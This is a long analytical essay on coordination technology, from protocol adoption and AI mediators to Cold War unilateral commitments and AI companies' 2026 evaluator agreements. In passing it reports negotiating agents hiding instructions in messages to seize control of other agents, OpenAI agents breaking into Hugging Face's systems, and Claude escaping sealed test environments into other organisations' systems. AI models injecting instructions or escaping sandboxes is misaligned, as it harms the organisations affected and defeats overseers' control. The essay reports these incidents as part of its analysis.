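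IPv6 replaces the internet's original addresses, of which there are only about 4.3 billion, with an almost unlimited supply. Its designers published the main specification in 1998, but IPv6 can't communicate directly with the old system. A company that adopted IPv6 before others therefore had to pay to run both systems to reach the same people. Most companies found it easier to share old addresses among many devices. The share of Google's users connecting by IPv6 rose from less than 1 per cent at the start of 2012 to almost half in 2025. The early gains went mainly to fast-growing networks that couldn't get enough old addresses, such as the Indian mobile operator Jio. Governments have also pushed for adoption, and in 2020 the American government ordered its agencies to move most of their equipment to IPv6.

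Avramopoulos observes that mobile networks moved quickly from 3G to 4G and 5G, while the internet's core protocols proved hard to change. A mobile operator can replace its own masts and start selling a faster service without waiting for other operators. He adds that designs that fit into the existing internet usually improve it less than designs built from scratch.

| Tool | Available since | What a lone adopter gets | What drove adoption | Adoption |
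|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free HTTPS certificates | 2015 | Protection for its visitors | Sponsors, then pressure from browsers | 95–99% of Chrome visits since about 2020 |
| DANE for websites | 2012 | Nothing | Nobody | Essentially none (2019) |
| Certificate Transparency | 2013 | For an authority, mostly embarrassment | Browsers' rules | Required by browsers with over 90% of users (2024) |
| RPKI | 2011 | Little, until large carriers check | Low cost and a few large carriers | Half of older-type routes (May 2024) |
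| BGPsec | 2017 | Nothing | Nobody | Practically none |
| IPv6 | 1998 | More addresses for networks that are short of them | Scarcity, with some government orders | Almost half of Google's users (2025) |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, and they differ in more than their value to a lone adopter. BGPsec, for example, is also technically demanding. But comparing it with RPKI is fairly informative, since both protect the same system and have to persuade the same networks. Supporters of coordination technology can point to the small number of carriers that got RPKI adoption started without a general agreement, as the critical-mass argument would predict, while critics can note that BGPsec, a sound design that gave nothing to its early adopters and had no one to impose it, was hardly adopted.

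### AI mediators, negotiators and arbitrators

One willing group can use AI mediation even if no others do. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in October 2024. Its studies involved 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several statements that the group might agree on, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule chose the winner. The members then criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

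The researchers compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, who saw the same opinions and were paid more if the group liked what they wrote. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Group members' views also tended to move closer together, and the results were similar in an online citizens' assembly that reflected the British population.

The advantage is real but modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Nobody was bound by the statements, and no participant had a secret to protect or a strong reason to mislead the machine. The experiment shows that AI can help people find words they agree on, but not that it can help people who want incompatible things. Finding out whether their aims are incompatible is still useful.

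Negotiation software can be worth having even when only one side has it. In a 2021 pilot, Walmart had a chatbot negotiate with 89 suppliers, mostly over terms too small for its buyers to spend time on. Its managers reported that 64 per cent of the suppliers reached a deal and that Walmart saved 1.5 per cent. The suppliers needed only a web browser. These figures come from the company that bought the system, and Walmart's suppliers have strong reasons to respond when it asks to negotiate.

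In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published results from a larger test. People wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better overall, and domineering ones were good at taking a larger share. Some agents also used tricks that would make little sense against a person, such as hiding instructions in their messages to take control of the other agent. Software that negotiates supplier contracts well might therefore be dangerous to use in talks with a hostile government.

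Arbitration requires consent from both parties, but they are usually already signing a contract together. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, one of the largest arbitration bodies, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Both parties must choose it. The system, trained partly on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, assesses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs.

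The association had an advantage because businesses already named it in their contracts, much as IdenTrust had one because browsers already trusted it. But because a human signs the rulings, the service doesn't yet test whether people will accept a machine's ruling on its own. Forethought suggests an easier test, in which an AI system decides the same cases as a human arbitrator without affecting the outcome. An arbitration firm could run this test alone and learn how often the two agree.

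Forethought expects businesses to pay for faster facilitation, negotiation and arbitration. Its networking tool, which matches people who might want to work together, needs a critical mass of members to make many matches, so Forethought suggests starting in small communities. It doesn't expect commerce alone to fund confidential monitoring, so it looks to governments and charities.

Sponsors sometimes pay for a shared good, as they did with Let's Encrypt. But Let's Encrypt asked them for only a few million dollars a year, and companies like Mozilla and Cisco gained from a safer web whatever their competitors did. A monitor reliable enough for rival governments would probably cost much more, and its sponsors would gain little until both sides used it. ARIA's £50 million suggests that research funding is easier to find than a first customer.

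### Harms from partial adoption

If coordination tools work first for small groups that already trust each other, the first beneficiaries may be groups whose cooperation harms others, such as cartels. Members of a cartel agree to keep prices high, but each can gain by secretly undercutting the others. Suppose honest members earn 3 each, a secret cheat earns 4, and everyone earns 1 once a price war starts. These payoffs are the same as those of the two AI developers, so a monitor that catches a third of cheating would make the cartel stable too. An auditor that checked members' invoices without showing one firm's customers to another would be well suited to this monitoring.

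After pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used sudden changes in how stations set prices to infer which had adopted it. Where two stations competed, profit margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by more than a quarter if both did. The stations may never have agreed on anything, but the pattern is still worrying because drivers paid the higher margins without having any say in the adoption.

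An American case is closer to Forethought's neutral intermediary. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, accusing it of using competing landlords' confidential data to help them keep rents up. RealPage denied breaking the law. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, it accepted limits on its use of private data, including a requirement that it train its models only on leases at least a year old.

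People planning a coup could use conditional pledges. An officer who would join only if enough others did takes a great risk by asking around. A system that kept each pledge secret until enough people had pledged would remove much of that risk, as it would for whistleblowers or protesters. Forethought also warns that expensive tools may reach wealthy users first.

Partial adoption can also set one bloc against another. Suppose American and European developers used confidential monitoring to slow down together. Their example might persuade China that a wider agreement was practical. But the developers could also use the monitoring to pool their research without fully trusting one another, which would give Chinese officials reason to race harder. Those officials might not be able to tell whether the developers were slowing down or pooling research.

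Supporters reply that designers can choose versions that help honest users more than dishonest ones. Forethought suggests, for instance, that open facilitation has little potential for misuse, and that software for finding weaknesses in an organisation's rules is safer if everybody has it. It also argues that somebody will build such tools anyway, so careful people should build them first. That is a reason to get involved, but it doesn't show that the safer designs work. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which designs are best and has seen no convincing analysis by others. For matchmaking, it sees no good way yet to prevent both surveillance and collusion, because the secrecy that prevents surveillance also allows collusion.

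Existing cases show that some limits are possible. Certificate Transparency makes hidden certificates useless in most browsers, so an attacker has to leave evidence in public. The RealPage settlement restricts the data a product can use. But Let's Encrypt gives certificates to anybody who controls a domain, including people who run fake banking sites. Aas and colleagues list such fraud among the problems Let's Encrypt hasn't solved.

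A similar limit on a confidential monitor might require users to register their agreement, but not the data behind it, with a competition regulator. This could work if a trusted organisation ran the monitor, because a cartel would struggle to find another operator that all its members trusted. The limit would be much weaker if anyone could copy the software and remove the rule. Nobody has yet shown that a monitor can be private enough for rivals to use and still exclude cartels.

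### Why a great power is harder to exclude than a website

Browsers can impose rules on websites because almost every site depends on them. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show full-page warnings on sites whose certificates depend on authorities with a certain older kind of key. El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas* reports that about a quarter of the certificates Chrome now trusts are affected, but over 99 per cent of those will expire before the deadline. The owners mostly just have to renew with a different chain of authorities, which can be free.

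Browser makers have also acted against state bodies. In 2015 Google and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from CNNIC, a Chinese agency, after a company it had authorized issued false ones for Google's sites. In 2019 Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked a certificate that Kazakhstan's government was telling citizens to install, which would have let the government read their encrypted traffic. But when sanctions cut Russian sites off from Western certificate authorities in 2022, Russia set up its own and urged people to use Russian browsers that accepted it. This left Russian users worse off, but the government didn't have to give in.

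A great power told to accept AI monitoring could do the same on a larger scale. The United States can attach location rules to the chips it exports, for example, but not to those China makes. Excluding China from trade would hurt the countries that excluded it, whereas Google loses almost nothing when it blocks a badly run website. AI monitoring also demands far more than web encryption does. A certificate reveals no trade secrets, and no bank is worse off because another bank encrypts its site, but monitoring a rival's AI development requires access to the rival's secrets and may cause it to lose a lead.

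The comparison works better for companies. A few cloud providers, insurers or government buyers could refuse to deal with AI developers that lacked an approved monitor, so the first developer to install one would benefit immediately. A government could also test the tool on these early adopters before proposing it to a rival government.

### What would settle the point

One useful trial would be to pay a single AI developer to install a confidential monitor, then stop paying after a year. If the developer kept it, perhaps because it caught thieves or satisfied an insurer, the monitor would be useful enough to a lone adopter to spread as HTTPS did. If the developer removed it, supporters would need either more partners at the start or somebody able to impose it. The monitor should reveal information to others during the trial, because a developer would have little reason to remove one that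 reported to nobody, and keeping it would prove little.

The American Arbitration Association could publish how many parties choose its AI arbitrator when a human is also available, and how many use it again. A later version whose awards no human signs, perhaps for disputes over small sums, would show how much of the demand depends on having a human involved.

Researchers could test the misuse problem in a laboratory market. They would ask some groups of sellers to fix prices without any tool, others with an unrestricted monitor, and others with a monitor designed to prevent price-fixing. If prices rose as much with the restricted monitor as with the unrestricted one, the claim that good design can keep cartels from using these tools would be in serious doubt. If prices rose no more than without any tool, designers would have their first good evidence for the claim, though they would still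 have to stop sellers from getting the unrestricted version.

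## Whether one-sided commitments by governments and AI companies are matched

A company that buys a better lock for its servers benefits whatever its rivals do, but one that delays its next AI model keeps losing ground until its rivals delay theirs. If rivals are to slow down without a prior agreement, one of them may have to take a step that puts it at a disadvantage and hope that the others follow. Governments tried this several times during the Cold War, and AI companies began to try it in 2026.

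### Small steps and costly signals

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood described an arms race as a spiral in which each side answers threats with threats, and proposed that one side start reversing it. That side would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the rival to reply in kind. If the rival did, the next concession would be bigger. If the rival tried to take advantage, the first side would resist, and it would keep enough weapons throughout to defend itself. Osgood called this plan "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction".

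President Kennedy knew the book, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't, and within two months the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. This is encouraging, but the two countries had been negotiating a ban for years, so the treaty might have come anyway.

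In 2000 the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a step like Kennedy's reassures a rival only if an untrustworthy government would not have taken it. A government that planned to cheat might also make a concession, to put its rival off guard.

Developers have difficulty proving that they would match a rival's restraint. Suppose developer B doesn't know whether developer A is honest and would match B's restraint, or is an exploiter and would race in secret while B held back. If B isn't convinced that A is honest, the race goes on and A gets a payoff of 1. If B is convinced, an honest A gets 3 and an exploiter gets 4, so being believed is worth 2 to an honest developer and 3 to an exploiter. If A donated to charity to prove its honesty, an exploiter would be willing to give more than an honest developer, so no donation could show that A was honest. A convincing step has to lower an honest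 developer's payoff by less than 2 and an exploiter's by more than 3. Dismantling equipment that is useful only for a secret race might qualify, because an honest developer wouldn't plan to use it.

A also has to consider the chance that B won't respond. If an honest A gives up 0.5 by taking a step, the step is worth taking when A thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that B will follow. If A gives up 1.5, the chance must be above 75 per cent. This is a good reason to begin with small steps, as Osgood advised. But if a step means giving up only 0.1, an exploiter will take it whenever it has more than about a 3 per cent chance of fooling B, so B learns almost nothing from it.

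Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe a long debate over this difficulty. Some theorists believe that states have to assume the worst about each other. Others think that well-meaning states should always be able to find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be credible but not so much that it is too risky to send. Yoder and Haynes say that little empirical work has examined how states reassure one another, so the debate relies heavily on a few historical cases.

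### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985

On 28 July 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States also stopped testing.

The United States kept testing nuclear weapons during the Soviet Union's unilateral moratorium. As The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* recounts, Gorbachev extended the moratorium in January 1986 and promised to continue it until the next American test. After that test, on 10 April, the Soviet news agency announced that the moratorium was over, but Gorbachev extended it again after the Chernobyl accident. By December the Soviet government had counted 24 American tests, four of them unannounced, and said it could not hold back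 alone indefinitely, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. An internal document from the same month, Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), proposed resuming after the first American test of 1987. The Americans tested in February, and by September the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*.

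The American government's desire to test explains its refusal better than poor monitoring does. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect most underground explosions, as Time pointed out while the halt was still in force. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, note that the United States was in the middle of modernizing its nuclear forces, while Soviet modernization had slowed. That December, Reagan concluded that the country would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

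American officials also doubted that the Soviets were giving anything up by halting their tests. They thought Moscow had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before the halt, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and had no more to do. In Kydd's terms, they saw a step that an untrustworthy government would also have taken. Some remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had started a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly abandoned it three years later. Officials also took the halt for propaganda because Gorbachev announced it on television the day after he wrote to Reagan. They were partly right about Soviet motives, since a Soviet paper written for the 1986 Reykjavik summit explained how limits on testing could hold back American work on space weapons. But the Soviets went on to halt testing for 19 months while the United States kept testing. This was a much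 greater sacrifice than the original five-month offer, and so a stronger signal, but it didn't change the American answer.

In July 1985 the Reagan administration invited Soviet experts to the Nevada test site to measure an American explosion with any instruments they thought necessary, according to a December statement in the Reagan Library (1985). The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction. The Soviets did not reciprocate until January 1988, by which time relations had improved a great deal. That month each country's experts visited the other's test site, and later that year the two governments ran a joint experiment in measuring explosions. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground tests. Bidgood and Revill think the Soviet moratorium helped by reviving the subject, though it never brought the American halt the Soviets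 wanted.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy the short-range nuclear weapons that its ground forces kept overseas. Its surface ships and attack submarines would also normally no longer carry tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* records that on 5 October the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, among other weapons. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, each announced further steps the following January. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the fastest large reduction in its history.

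This is probably the best example of the kind of exchange Osgood hoped for, though the two governments had unusual reasons to act. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, which raised fears about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Bush ordered a plan because a treaty would take too long, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. UCS's *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* quotes Susan Koch, who worked on arms control for Bush, as saying that most of the American measures didn't depend on a Soviet reply. Bush therefore risked little if Gorbachev didn't respond.

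Gorbachev also had little reason to refuse. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that Bush had taken up ideas Gorbachev had proposed years earlier. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, add that Moscow needed the savings even more than Washington did.

Neither side could properly check what the other had done. That October, the two presidents agreed to hold talks that would give Washington a way to follow the Soviet cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks*. Gorbachev had also proposed negotiating a verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but the Americans weren't prepared to, and the Soviet Union soon fell apart. The two sides never set up data exchanges or inspections. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* calls the promises "reciprocal unilateral commitments" that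 bound the governments politically but not legally.

A rival's promise can be worthless without verification. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the international ban that followed in 1972 but then secretly expanded its own programme.

Comparing 1985 with 1991 gives critics of coordination technology some support. The Americans refused to match the Soviet promises of 1985, although they could check most of them, while the Soviets matched the American promises of 1991 within eight days, although they could check much less. Each government's goals seem to have mattered more than its ability to verify the other's promises. Verification may still be useful, since the 1991 promises might have lasted longer with it, and two cases can't establish a rule. Bidgood and Revill, who also studied the American decision of 1969, warn against generalizing even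 from three cases. They suggest that a rival is more likely to follow when both sides are at a similar stage of modernizing their weapons and when the first step requires a significant sacrifice and is hard to reverse.

A one-sided commitment can still delay an arms race even if no one matches it. In 2019 Russia declared that it would not deploy the intermediate-range missiles that a collapsing treaty had banned. Western governments didn't reciprocate and the moratorium has since ended, but Dmitry Stefanovich argues in an annex to the study that it slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat.

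### What AI companies have promised and done

Anthropic made the most demanding one-sided promise of any AI company when it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under its rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One would expect this change from a company that thought its rivals wouldn't follow its example.

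The July letter from AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the American government to work on tools, which the government could start doing without a rival's agreement. The letter didn't ask any company to go first, and its signers committed themselves to very little.

That same month OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. On 29 September executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and interprets the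 accord as a sign that there would be no government regulation for now.

The companies then had to settle the details. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of their "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its talks, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

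Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. When Anthropic named Faculty in September, it said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

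OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One run only, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
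| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

The agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to talk to other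 employees.

For an agreement between rivals, the more important gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic would therefore learn little from them about whether OpenAI was keeping a promise to slow down, even if OpenAI gave the assessors everything they asked for.

But the rules on publishing have improved during the year. In June METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about a model it had tested. From 21 July to 11 August METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, piloted a form of embedded evaluation at OpenAI. They gave the company a 61-page report and published a broad summary. They weren't free to reveal what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring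 system in pilot review*. Under the November terms, Apollo can say how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Assessors will also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Either way, the firings may discourage other employees from speaking to the assessors.

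Anthropic announced the delay to its next model two weeks after these agreements. OpenAI's leaders responded with their proposal for flexible limits but didn't announce a delay.

### The United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to talk, but neither has been the first to make a more demanding commitment. After a summit in Washington in late September, they announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry gave a similar account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and both leaders agreed that AI should remain under human control.

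On 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up the channel. He expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. At a regional summit that day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

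Washington had also just tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures, the kind of escalation Osgood wanted to reverse.

Even a warning channel needs preparation that each government has to do alone. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't meet the reporting requirement for the United States. Either government could pass such a rule without giving up any lead in AI, and it would learn more about its own companies. That makes domestic reporting a promising first step, though it would prove little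 to the rival government.

### Restraint, openness and tools

The party that goes first gives its rival a lead if it exercises restraint, and risks exposing secrets or embarrassing itself if it is open. If it builds a tool, it bears the expense, and others may use the tool without paying.

| First step | Kind | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|
| American pledge on atmospheric tests, 1963 | Restraint | Signed a treaty within two months |
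| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | Restraint | Continued testing |
| American nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Restraint | Announced similar steps in eight days |
| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | Restraint | Declined to reciprocate |
| Anthropic's delayed training, November 2026 | Restraint | Proposed limits, with no delay in OpenAI's first reply |
| American invitation to Nevada, 1985 | Openness | Exchanged visits in 1988 |
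| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Openness | Promised the same that day and began a narrower programme in November |
| American work on a missile scanner, from 1983 | Tools | Accepted its use under the 1987 treaty |

Rivals matched restraint in two cases out of five, and the fifth case is only days old. They matched openness in both cases, though late in one and incompletely in the other. These cases are well known rather than a fair sample, so the proportions mean little. A more useful question is why openness might get a better response.

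One reason is the low cost. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or two years of one person's work, which is a trivial expense for a company that size. OpenAI's secrets are worth far more, but it can protect many of them by limiting the team's access. Companies can also open up to each other at the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 when they ran their safety tests on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that each relaxed some of its safeguards for the tests.

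Openness can also be the kind of signal that Kydd described. An evaluator who can look anywhere and publish anything does little harm to an honest company and a lot to a dishonest one. Suppose full access lowers an honest developer's payoff by 0.5 and an exploiter's by 3.5, because the evaluator would probably expose the exploiter's secret race. Only the honest developer would accept. If the company can choose whom the evaluator meets and what it sees, the exploiter's loss might fall to 1, and then both would accept. So the restrictions that make it easy for a company to match a rival's openness also make the match less reassuring.

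It makes less sense to ask whether rivals match a tool, because they may only need to accept it. The Soviet Union, for example, just had to let the Americans install their scanner, and it did so after political changes that the scanner hadn't caused. The nearest recent equivalent is METR's October proposal for how to assess a company's models for misalignment. METR could write it without anyone's permission, and critics could immediately compare OpenAI's narrower agreement with it. A tool can thus be useful to outsiders before any company accepts it in full, and the builder loses very little if nobody does.

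### Other reasons for moving together

OpenAI might have brought in outside evaluators even if Anthropic had never promised to. It had argued for independent testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and its trial with METR and Redwood ended a month before Anthropic's pledge. Both companies had also experienced alarming incidents. Anthropic's model Claude had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organizations' systems.

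The companies were also under legal pressure. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, and California sued OpenAI in the same week that OpenAI announced its four assessors. OpenAI described the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and didn't mention Altman's promise to match Anthropic. Companies may have expected to need evaluators eventually anyway. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposals for regulation would require the largest developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them within six months of the rules taking effect.

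But these pressures don't explain why Altman promised the same unusual thing as Amodei on the same day. OpenAI had had two months since the Hugging Face attack to promise employee-like access, so Anthropic's move probably determined what OpenAI promised and when. The pressures seem to explain more about what OpenAI delivered. Its strongest promise came before the accord, when federal rules looked more likely, and the narrower programme came after. That fits with fear of regulation driving OpenAI, though contracts are often narrower than speeches for more ordinary reasons.

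The 1991 withdrawals raise a similar question, because the attempted coup had alarmed both governments. If shared alarm makes rivals willing to act, a first step can still help them choose when and how to do so. That is useful in an assurance game, but much less useful in a calm year or when one side still prefers to race. In that case, people who hope to start with one-sided steps would have to prepare their proposals and wait for a crisis.

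### Tests in 2027

OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a wider study of its monitoring. If these go ahead on better terms, the November agreements will look like the first of Osgood's graduated steps. If OpenAI postpones or narrows them once the lawsuits and press coverage have subsided, it was probably responding more to pressure than to Anthropic.

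A cleaner test would be for Anthropic to take a further step toward openness in a month with little other news. It could announce the step several weeks in advance, and researchers could record beforehand what would count as a match and how long rivals had to respond. They could then compare the companies that matched the step with others facing the same laws and investigations. A single round wouldn't prove much, because a company might match the step for an unrelated reason, but several rounds could show whether rivals respond to the steps or to the news.

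Restraint is harder to test because outsiders have to know that it happened. Anthropic could let its embedded evaluators see the original schedule for its next model and certify when pretraining began. It could then offer to delay another six weeks if OpenAI let evaluators certify an equal delay. As in an assurance contract, Anthropic would lose nothing if OpenAI refused. A refusal would suggest that OpenAI would rather race than have both companies delay, or that it doesn't trust the evaluators. Asking OpenAI to name evaluators it would trust might show which.

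The United States or China could test the incident channel by being the first to use it, reporting an accident involving one of its own AI systems in enough detail to be useful. If the other government later reported an accident of its own in similar detail, it would have matched the step. If it stayed silent, there might have been nothing to report, so its silence would count as evidence of a failure to match only if somebody else discovered an incident it had known about.
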